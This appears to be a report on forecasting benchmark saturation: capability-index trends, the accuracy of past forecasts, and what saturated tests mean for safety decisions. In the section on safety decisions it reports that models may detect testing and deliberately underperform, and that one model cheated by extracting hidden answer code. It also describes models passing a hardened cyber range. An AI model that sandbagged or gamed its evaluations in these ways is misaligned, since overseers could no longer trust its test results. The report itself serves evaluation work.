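Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of the joint model's ability estimates as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The leading score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, according to Epoch AI's analysis of data up to the start of September 2026. Among models without reasoning, the rate was 6 points a year.

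If this trend continues, a leading model released on 1 January 2027 should score about 170, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176. The interval is about ten points wide, which equals almost nine months of progress at the current pace. So even with an index built from dozens of benchmarks, forecasters can't predict very precisely how capable the next leading model will be or when it will saturate a test.

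The pace has changed at least once. Epoch AI earlier estimated that it nearly doubled in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, several months before the first reasoning models. The 8-point estimate is uncertain because it relies partly on sparse data from 2021 and 2022.

The trend may now be changing again. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, when the trend line was at 168. That score is about five months ahead of the trend, but only at the edge of the 90% interval. The comparison may also be slightly off, because *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry) describes a change in how Epoch AI calculates the index.

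One model above the trend doesn't prove that progress has sped up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers other explanations for why an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, was above the trend. The result might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after falling behind. The company might also have made an unusually large increase in training compute, which would bring future progress forward but couldn't be repeated indefinitely.

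A one-off jump and a lasting increase in pace affect saturation forecasts differently. A jump of six index points brings every saturation date forward by about five months. A faster pace shortens the time remaining for each benchmark in proportion, so it most affects the benchmarks that were expected to last longest.

### Twice the pace, half the life

The joint model shows why the effect is proportional. A benchmark's score rises from 20% to 80% when ability grows by 2.77/α, whenever that happens. If ability grows by g units a year, the useful life in years is:

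2.77 / (αg)

Doubling g, the number of points the index gains per year, halves the time a benchmark lasts. On SWE-Bench Pro, the fitted slope means that the rise in score spans about ten index points, which takes 8.5 months at 14 points a year. At 28 points a year, a benchmark with the same range would last only 4.3 months. To last 8.5 months at that rate, it would need tasks whose difficulty spans twice as wide a range.

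Evidence for such a change comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models, using the company's own version of the capability index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

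The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations: the index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, which makes a one-off jump in compute a less likely explanation.

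The table applies these estimates to the invented benchmark on which GPT-5 scored 40%, as if the faster pace had begun on the day of GPT-5's release.

| Pace compared with 0.55 units a year | Months from GPT-5's release to 90% |
|---|---|
| The same | 17.7 |
| 1.4 times | 12.7 |
| 1.9 times | 9.3 |
| 2.8 times | 6.3 |

Dividing the SWE-Bench Pro figure of 8.5 months by 1.9 in the same way would be a mistake. Both of its scores come from roughly the period in which METR found the faster pace, so the slope already includes any acceleration. Only further acceleration would shorten the estimate.

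Anthropic's pace is also an imperfect guide to when a benchmark will saturate, because that happens when the leading models do well on it, whichever company made them. If Anthropic was behind and has been catching up, its models could improve twice as fast for a while without bringing saturation forward by nearly as much.

The acceleration might also continue past a single doubling. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) considers what would happen if it compounds. If the pace doubled smoothly every year, the invented benchmark would reach 90% after about 12 months instead of 18, and a second benchmark needing the same growth in ability would take only about seven months more. Even a forecast that allowed for one doubling would then eventually give dates that were too late.

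### How soon would a forecaster notice?

Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which models' ability suddenly began to grow twice as fast. They fitted a line with one bend and raised an alarm if the slope after the bend was sufficiently steeper than the slope before it. With moderate noise and all models speeding up, the method detected the doubling within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which grew about fourfold when noise rose from half the usual amount to four times the usual amount.

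Three months is a long delay for a benchmark that is already well up the curve. Suppose a benchmark has 12 months left at the old pace when the pace doubles, which cuts the time left to six months. When the alarm comes three months later, the benchmark has three months left, but nine according to the old forecast.

The method also raises too many false alarms. In simulations where the pace never changed, it detected a change 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the data. If the pace doubles in one period out of ten, and the method always detects it, fewer than a quarter of its alarms will be real. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look for other evidence.

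The method can also miss real changes. On the historical data, the best-fitting bend was in April 2024, and the pace afterwards was 1.95 times the pace before. The threshold for an alarm was 2, so the method would have narrowly missed the largest acceleration in the data.

### Predicting scores before anyone runs the test

All these methods need scores from at least a few models on the benchmark. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model can predict scores from a written description of the benchmark alone. Accurate predictions would help a team choose between benchmark ideas before paying anyone to write the questions.

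One study collected 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o from 1,519 papers. For each result, a language model described the task, the source of the data, how the answers were graded and how GPT-4 or GPT-4o was prompted. The description left out the benchmark's name and any scores. Other models then read the description and predicted the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

GPT-5 did best, with an average error of about 15 points. Guessing the average score every time gave an error of 21 points on results from 2023 and 2024, and 23 on results from 2025. GPT-5 did about equally well on both periods. The 2025 papers came out after its training data ended, so memory of published results can't explain much of its success. On 79 results from papers too new for search engines to have indexed, its error was 15.0 points, or 14.1 when it could search for related work.

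People also seem to find the task hard. Seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning made 140 predictions from the same descriptions. They were off by an average of 19.6 points, only slightly better than the 21.7 points from guessing the average.

An error of 15 points is large for a test that might start at 30%. If the score then rises at the SWE-Bench Pro slope, it reaches 90% after 9.4 months from a true start of 30%, 12.1 months from 15% and 7.4 months from 45%. The slope matters more than the start, but a description doesn't provide it. With a start of 30% and a slope of 0.15 a month, the benchmark takes 20 months to reach 90%.

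Comparing two versions of a test is easier than predicting the score on either. Park and colleagues had GPT-5 predict scores on different parts of the same benchmark, with the tested model and the grading held constant. GPT-5 ranked pairs of parts correctly much more often than chance, and it was more accurate when the true scores were further apart. A benchmark team could use such predictions to choose the harder of two drafts, even if it had little idea how long either would last.

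The predictions respond to features that should affect difficulty. When the researchers changed only the number of answer options in 50 descriptions, using between 2 and 20 options, the predicted score fell in every case as they added options. But they did not run the altered tests, so they can't tell whether the predicted scores fell by the right amount.

Among the 100 worst predictions of accuracy, 34% relied too heavily on what a model would score by guessing, and 32% underestimated how mistakes build up when a task has several steps. The second error would be serious for agent benchmarks, where a single task may take hundreds of steps.

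GPT-5's confidence ratings gave some indication of which predictions were likely to be wrong. On the newest papers, its average error fell to 9.3 points for the 23 predictions with confidence ratings above 50%. A team that ignored the less confident predictions would have no forecast for most of its ideas.

Real proposals would probably be harder to judge than these descriptions, which came from finished papers and so included details a team might not have settled while planning. The study also covered only GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were several generations behind the leading models by late 2026. To forecast a saturation date from a description, a team would have to predict the scores of at least two models of different ability accurately enough to estimate a slope. With errors of around 15 points on each score, the team would get a much better estimate of the slope by running a small pilot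 version of the test.

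## How accurate have forecasts of benchmark scores been?

Most forecasters have expected benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they did. The main exception is SWE-bench Verified, where three separate forecasts were too high. Forecasts looking up to about a year ahead have typically missed by about 10 percentage points. Models have reached the scores in several longer-range forecasts years earlier than predicted.

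### The first contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, ran a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind, with prizes for predicting the best scores on MATH, MMLU and two other benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The record on MATH at the time was 6.9%, and the combined forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%. The actual best score was 50.3%, from Minerva, a model with extra training on scientific and mathematical text that Google announced in the last days before the deadline. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025. Their MMLU forecast was closer, at 57.1% compared with a result of 67.5%.

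The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament followed in 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting mostly geopolitical events, or experts on various risks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to what later happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
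|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more capture of carbon dioxide from the air than the world had achieved by 2024, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions with known answers, on subjects from AI to nuclear weapons, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat that rule.

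A tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus showed a similar split between benchmarks and other measures. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the site's combined forecasts on 69 questions. The forecasts were too low for benchmark scores and too high for computing power and the number of new papers. Forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high, but chance could explain that. The contrast may partly reflect the choice of questions. For example, one measure of computing power came from a list of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, so slow growth there is weak evidence about AI.

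### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

More recent forecasts are easier to score because many gave an exact number for a named benchmark. The largest set comes from a survey that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (AI Digest, *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published their two-step forecasts, which they fitted to the results of the best public systems where those existed. AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, included a predicted score for that summer. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, checked that prediction in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

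*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts for 2026 and later from 339 experts in industry, universities and policy. Benjamin Todd, who was on the panel, reviewed the results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey for 2025, published new forecasts in January 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

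In the table, a plus sign means the result was higher than the forecast. For targets at the end of 2026 or later, the result is the best score so far. RE-Bench gives 0 for the starting code and 1 for an expert's solution, and a model can score above 1.

| Forecaster | Made | For | Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest | Aug 2021 | Jun 2022 | MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +38 |
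| Steinhardt's contest | Aug 2021 | Jun 2022 | MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10 |
| AI Digest survey | winter 2024-25 | Dec 2025 | FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | +1 |
| AI Digest survey | winter 2024-25 | Dec 2025 | OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | +13 |
| AI Digest survey | winter 2024-25 | Dec 2025 | Cybench | 62% | 82% | +20 |
| AI Digest survey | winter 2024-25 | Dec 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | -7 |
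| AI Digest survey | winter 2024-25 | Dec 2025 | RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Feb 2025 | Jan 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 80.9% | -6 |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Feb 2025 | Jan 2026 | Cybench | 66% | 82% | +16 |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Feb 2025 | Jan 2026 | RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | +0.40 |
| AI 2027 | Apr 2025 | mid-2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 85% | 74.5% | -11 |
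| Expert panel | late 2025 | 2026 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 14% | at least 33% | at least +19 |
| Todd | 2025 | Dec 2026 | LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% | 53% | +30 |
| Todd | 2025 | Dec 2026 | FrontierMath | 32% | 94% | +62 |
| Expert panel | 2025 | 2030 | FrontierMath | 75% | 94% | +19 |
| Cotra | Jan 2026 | Dec 2026 | FrontierMath | 80% | 94% | +14 |
| Cotra | Jan 2026 | Dec 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 | 174 | +5 |

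It is too early to judge the forecasts in the 2026 and 2030 rows fairly. A forecast for the end of 2026 can already have proved too low, but it can't prove too high until the year is over. Scoring forecasts early therefore makes forecasters look more pessimistic than they were.

Nine of the percentage forecasts have reached their target dates. Six were too low and three too high, and the median miss was between 10 and 11 points. On the survey's four percentage benchmarks, the median forecasts missed by an average of 10 points, while assuming no change from the scores first listed in the survey would have been an average of 40 points too low.

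### Surprises from new models

The survey's forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right because it fell between two very different sets of answers. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the record from 2% to 24% and led people to expect more such jumps. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards.

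The errors in FrontierMath's answer key make the accurate forecast look even luckier. If the highest possible score under the old key was only 57% to 67%, then a score of 40.7% was between 61% and 71% of the maximum. Epoch AI's reviewer had thought in May 2025 that 75% was a reasonable forecast, because about three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. With a correct key, that forecast might have looked much more accurate, depending on whether the errors were in problems the models could solve.

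Reasoning models also left forecasters unsure which trend to extend. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the new pace continued. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can climb. On an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees the first rise shouldn't expect the next one to also be two points.

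Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was 62 points too low, partly because the answer key was corrected. Even on the old key, a model had scored 50% in March, 18 points above his forecast, with nine months of the year left.

Cotra forecast benchmark scores for 2026 by extending the recent trend. The leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 154 in January and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, which gives about 169 after one year. The leading score reached 174 in November, five to six months ahead of that pace. Cotra worked out that an index of 169 corresponded to about 85% on FrontierMath, then lowered the forecast to 80% because progress usually slows near the top. The unadjusted 85% was closer to the 94% that models reached by September.

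Cotra also predicted what AI would be able to do outside benchmarks, such as finishing a Pokémon game or planning a wedding. An August check in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) found that models were reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. Progress was furthest ahead of the predictions in mathematics and roughly on schedule in event planning. Cotra notes that the tasks had to be easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI, so models may not be as far ahead of predictions on messier work.

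The expert panel's forecasts went out of date even sooner on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on the benchmark's hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025.

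That result is imprecise because the set had only 15 problems, as a reader noted in a comment on the institute's post. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and its score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 points. Each of the previous four best models had solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. The benchmark's problems also change over time, which may be why Todd gives a higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025. Models had reached the experts' 2030 forecast about five years early by either score.

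### The forecasts that were too high

All three overestimates were for SWE-bench Verified. Forecasters in the survey argued that reasoning models were well suited to its tasks, that developers worked hard to raise their scores on it, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI agreed with these arguments and was puzzled that the result wasn't closer to 90%.

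A likely reason is that the forecasts of 87% and 88% were both above what a perfect programmer could have scored without guessing or remembering hidden details. OpenAI's later audit implied that this ceiling was about 84%. If the 88% forecast meant 88% of the achievable score, it corresponded to a raw score of about 74%, and the models did better than that.

Epoch AI had doubted that flawed tasks were holding scores down. Other analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10%, and in Epoch AI's own runs, 87% of the tasks were solved by at least one model. But that 87% includes lucky guesses and memorized fixes from many models, so a single model relying on neither could still be limited to 84%. In April 2026 a model scored above 90%, apparently with help from memorization.

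FrontierMath's old answer key created the same problem for long-range forecasts. The experts' median forecast of 75% for 2030 and Cotra's forecast of 80% for 2026 were both above the highest score the key probably allowed. Those scores became possible only because Epoch AI corrected the key, so forecasting a score also involves predicting whether someone will fix the test.

### Old starting points and weak set-ups

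The survey's forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Some respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because doing so would invite scrutiny. Others said only that the tasks were hard and did not extrapolate from the trend. Claude Opus 4.5 went on to solve 32 of the 39 tasks Anthropic had set up from the benchmark's 40.

The survey also gave respondents an outdated record score of 35%, although a US government institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. The median forecast of 62% implies a rise of 1.11 logits from 35%. The same rise from 45% gives 71%, which would have missed by 11 points instead of 20, so checking the latest score first might have nearly halved the error.

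Pimpale and colleagues also underestimated scores on Cybench, partly because few people had tried to get the best out of models on it. For January 2026, they forecast 55% with a simple set-up and 66% with the best public systems. That 11-point gap was much smaller than the 33 points they expected on SWE-bench Verified. When developers work harder on a test, scores can rise faster than they did in the past.

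Their RE-Bench forecast had the same weakness, but to a greater degree. METR, which supplied the scores, said it had made little effort to improve the models' set-ups. No results from better systems were available, so the forecast of 0.73 was for poorly equipped models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13, but on only five of the seven tasks, so the comparison is rough. Nobody had tested some of the other leading models.

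OSWorld's maintainers altered most of its tasks in July 2025, during the forecast period, so the December score was for a different set of tasks from the one respondents had seen. Respondents with low forecasts expected models to struggle with images of the screen, but models could do many of the tasks without using the images. Neither problem would have shown up in a curve fitted to earlier scores.

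### Forecasts further ahead

The evidence on whether forecasts get worse as the target date gets further away depends on how one measures the error. Prieto found no sign that Metaculus did worse on questions resolving about two years ahead than on those resolving in less than a year. That analysis used a score that rewards putting a high probability near the true answer, and it mixed questions about benchmarks with questions about papers and share prices. Short-range forecasts can miss too. AI 2027 overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score by 11 points when forecasting only a few months ahead.

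Errors in dates seem to grow with the length of the forecast. The table compares how long forecasters expected models to take to reach a given score with how long the models actually took. "At most" means the models had passed the score by that time, possibly earlier.

| Score to reach | Forecaster | Expected wait in months | Actual wait in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 85% | AI 2027 | about 3 | 10 to 12 |
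| SWE-bench Verified, 90% | Pimpale and colleagues | 13 | 14 |
| Cybench, 90% | Pimpale and colleagues | 22 | at most 16 |
| RE-Bench, 1.0 | Pimpale and colleagues | 22 | at most 10 |
| MATH, 50% | Steinhardt's contest | about 46 | 10 |
| FrontierMath, 75% | Expert panel | over 60 | at most 15 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 33% | Expert panel | about 60 | about 1 |

Pimpale and colleagues' forecast of when SWE-bench Verified would saturate was off by only a month, although their forecast score for January was six points too high. Both were possible because the record stayed at 80.9% for a while and then jumped past 90%. The accuracy of the date was also partly luck, because the method assumed a ceiling of 100% and could not have accounted for models remembering answers to flawed tasks.

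Of the four forecasts that looked less than two years ahead, some expected progress too soon and others too late. The three longer forecasts were all years too late. The last two were scored before they came due, which biases the result, since a panel's forecast for 2030 can't yet prove too optimistic. Steinhardt's forecast for 2025 has come due, but it is only one case.

### Ranges that were too narrow, and some that were not

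A range is more useful to a planner than a single number if it contains the result as often as the forecaster intends. In the survey for 2025, about 130 to 150 people gave an 80% range for each benchmark. The share of ranges that contained the result was 87% for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. The average was 81%, very close to the intended 80%. The respondents judged their uncertainty about benchmarks well, at least for one year. They did worse on AI companies' revenue, where only 58% of their ranges contained the result.

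Other forecasters have done worse, or seem likely to. Carlini (2025) asked readers for 90% ranges on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. On one question about competitive programming, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no result could fall inside more than half of them. Three of Todd's five ranges contained the result, and progress was much faster than expected in the other two cases.

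Forecasts with very wide ranges are more likely to be right but less useful. For example, Pimpale and colleagues gave a 95% range almost eight years wide for when a RE-Bench score of 1 would be reached. The result probably fell inside that range, but the range was too wide for a team to plan much around.

Choosing the right people to ask doesn't remove the problem. In the survey, people who expected AI to match human workers by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. Experts did better than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, but still gave low probabilities to what happened. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked both groups to forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Their median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 and 3.5 hours.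 METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May.

AI forecasters may not help much either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds that the best systems now predict general events about as well as superforecasters, but the comparison extrapolates from human forecasts made in 2024. Superforecasters have also been among the worst at predicting AI benchmark scores.

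### How much margin to add

A team with a forecast for one or two years ahead should plan on having about half that time. If the forecast date is 20 months away, a replacement should be usable in 10. For the three dates that Pimpale and colleagues gave, this rule would have been early enough for SWE-bench Verified, roughly on time for Cybench and slightly late for RE-Bench. Halving the time would not have been nearly enough for the forecasts of four or five years, which are too unreliable to set a date for a replacement.

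A margin of 20 points above a one-year forecast would have covered every result so far except the one on MATH. The margin is less useful near the top of the scale, where adding 20 points to a forecast of 88% gives a score above 100%. For forecasts that high, knowing the benchmark's ceiling is more useful than widening the range.

Both margins come from very small samples. The nine percentage forecasts that have come due cover only six benchmarks, and the three dates behind the rule of halving come from one paper that used the same ratings of general ability for all of them. If ability rises faster than expected, forecasts that share these ratings will tend to be late together. Almost all the results also come from 2022 or from 2025 and 2026, when new training methods raised scores quickly. Halving the time would probably be too cautious in a slower period, but the past forecasts include no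 such period to test this.

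## What happens when models outgrow the tests used for safety decisions?

When a benchmark saturates earlier than forecast, it can no longer distinguish the top models, and people who compare them have to wait for a replacement. If the benchmark is a safety test, a safety team may also lose its main argument for releasing a model, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all justify releases partly by showing that a model lacks certain dangerous abilities.

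### What a failed test can rule out

A test can rule out an ability only if a model with that ability would almost certainly pass. A model's failure to solve a famous open problem in mathematics is no evidence that it can't break into a company's network, because most skilled hackers couldn't solve it either. The test has to be too hard for current models but no harder than the dangerous task.

Suppose a safety team thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and that a model with the ability would pass the team's test 95% of the time. The table shows how the result should change the team's estimate, depending on how often models without the ability also pass.

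| Test | Chance that a model without the ability passes | Estimate after a fail | Estimate after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5% | 0.6% | 68% |
| Saturated | 90% | 5.3% | 10.5% |

A pass on the saturated test barely changes the team's estimate. The team can no longer get the result that would have put the chance below 1%, but a pass doesn't show that the model is dangerous. The team might still want to start with an estimate above 10%, since a model that saturates one test is usually more capable in other ways too.

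A failed test is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if the testers used a poor set-up or the model held back. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) warns that AI systems typically detect when they are being tested, and that capable ones may deliberately lower their performance. If a model with the ability would fail the hard test half the time for either reason, a fail lowers the estimated chance that the model has the ability only to 5.5%.

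### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizons were meant to outlast ordinary benchmarks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

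chance of success = σ(β × log₂(h / t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is again the logistic function. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero, so the chance of success is 50%.

A 12-hour horizon means that a model is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours. Models usually finish several times faster than people, and their chance of success varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

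For safety decisions, the top of the uncertainty range matters more than the central estimate. In early 2026, one model's horizon was estimated at 12 hours, with an upper bound of 66 hours. If β is 0.5 and a dangerous project would take an expert 160 hours, or about a month of work, the model would have a 13% chance of completing it with a 12-hour horizon and a 35% chance with a 66-hour horizon.

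### Why the upper bound rises so fast

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is more than twice the length of the longest tasks in METR's suite, which take people about 30 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that to estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves, and Opus 4.6 had succeeded at over 80% of the tasks in the suite.

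The next table shows what happens in a simplified suite where the horizon depends entirely on ten 16-hour tasks and β is again 0.5.

| 16-hour tasks solved | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 16 hours |
| 6 of 10 | 28 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 52 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 109 hours |
| 9 of 10 | 336 hours |
| 10 of 10 | no upper limit |

The sixth success adds 12 hours to the estimate, and the ninth adds 227. The estimate from METR's real suite is less sensitive to any one task because tasks of other lengths also affect the curve. Even so, METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

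The statistical method also matters more near saturation. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake. The correction lowered horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on those for older models. It probably explains most of the change in the Opus 4.6 estimate from 14.5 hours to 12.

METR had already tried to prevent this problem by adding longer tasks. Its January 2026 suite lowered the upper bound for the previous model, Opus 4.5, from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But the longer tasks helped only briefly. Three weeks later, METR published its first result for Opus 4.6, and after the March correction that model's upper bound was 5.5 times its central estimate. In May, METR added a notice that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

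The long tasks also have the least certain lengths. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR introduced a new task suite on 20 November. It added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The leading horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

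The new horizons probably aren't on the same scale as the old ones. If a 12-hour horizon in February had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 68 hours by November. Either the old suite overestimated Opus 4.6, or the new tasks are harder for models than old tasks of the same length. In January, Cotra forecast that the leading horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, but decided in March, after the Opus 4.6 result, that this was much too conservative. The November result is close to the original forecast, so the nearly saturated suite may have made progress look faster than it was.

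METR's measurements have become harder to make, partly because models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. How long a person takes on a task is a poor guide to its difficulty when the model does the task better than the person.

Other tasks still reveal weaknesses in models, but people have to read and judge the work, so METR can't run them thousands of times as it can coding tasks. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs clearly useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

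Cheating can also spoil a measurement. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test environment, in one case by extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR reported a higher rate of detected cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR found and treated these attempts.

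Outside analysts have more confidence in the trend than in the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For the new result of 27 hours, that gives a range of 12 to 62 hours. An error of that size would shift a forecast by about four months, but it is a more serious problem for a safety team that wants to know whether a model can do a week's work today.

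The steady doubling of time horizons may also hide uneven progress in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes humans. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

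### The survey of sixteen researchers

When Opus 4.6 saturated Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, the company asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. They said no, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached ASL-4, the next level of the company's safety policy.

The researchers presumably knew the model from using it in their own work, which is closer to the ability in question than any benchmark. A survey is also quick enough to finish before a release. But all 16 worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and colleagues who talk every day can share a mistaken impression, so surveying more of them would not have fixed the problem.

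The question also set a very high bar, since a model can speed up research a lot without replacing anyone. METR guessed in its October assessment that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR still thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the company's newest models, could fully automate AI research.

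### From a small network to the hardest one

A cyber range is a simulated computer network where testers can safely check whether a model can carry out an attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds ranges of increasing difficulty. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

AISI then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models beat the hardest range, Zero Energy, without human help in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security than the April network, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity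 test* (Geo News, 2026). *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

The conditions favoured the models. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave them extra access at the start. The result doesn't show what the public versions would do, or whether either model could get past an active security team.

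Even so, a success here is much stronger evidence of danger than a high score on a saturated quiz. Few models without real hacking ability would get through a hardened network, so a success is like a pass on the hard test in the first table. AISI considers the result consistent with OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both models' cyber abilities.

Models also went from failing Zero Energy to passing it with very little warning. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June, failed every attempt, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, succeeded in every completed run. A forecaster who knew only whether each model had won would have seen only failures until a model had already outgrown the test.

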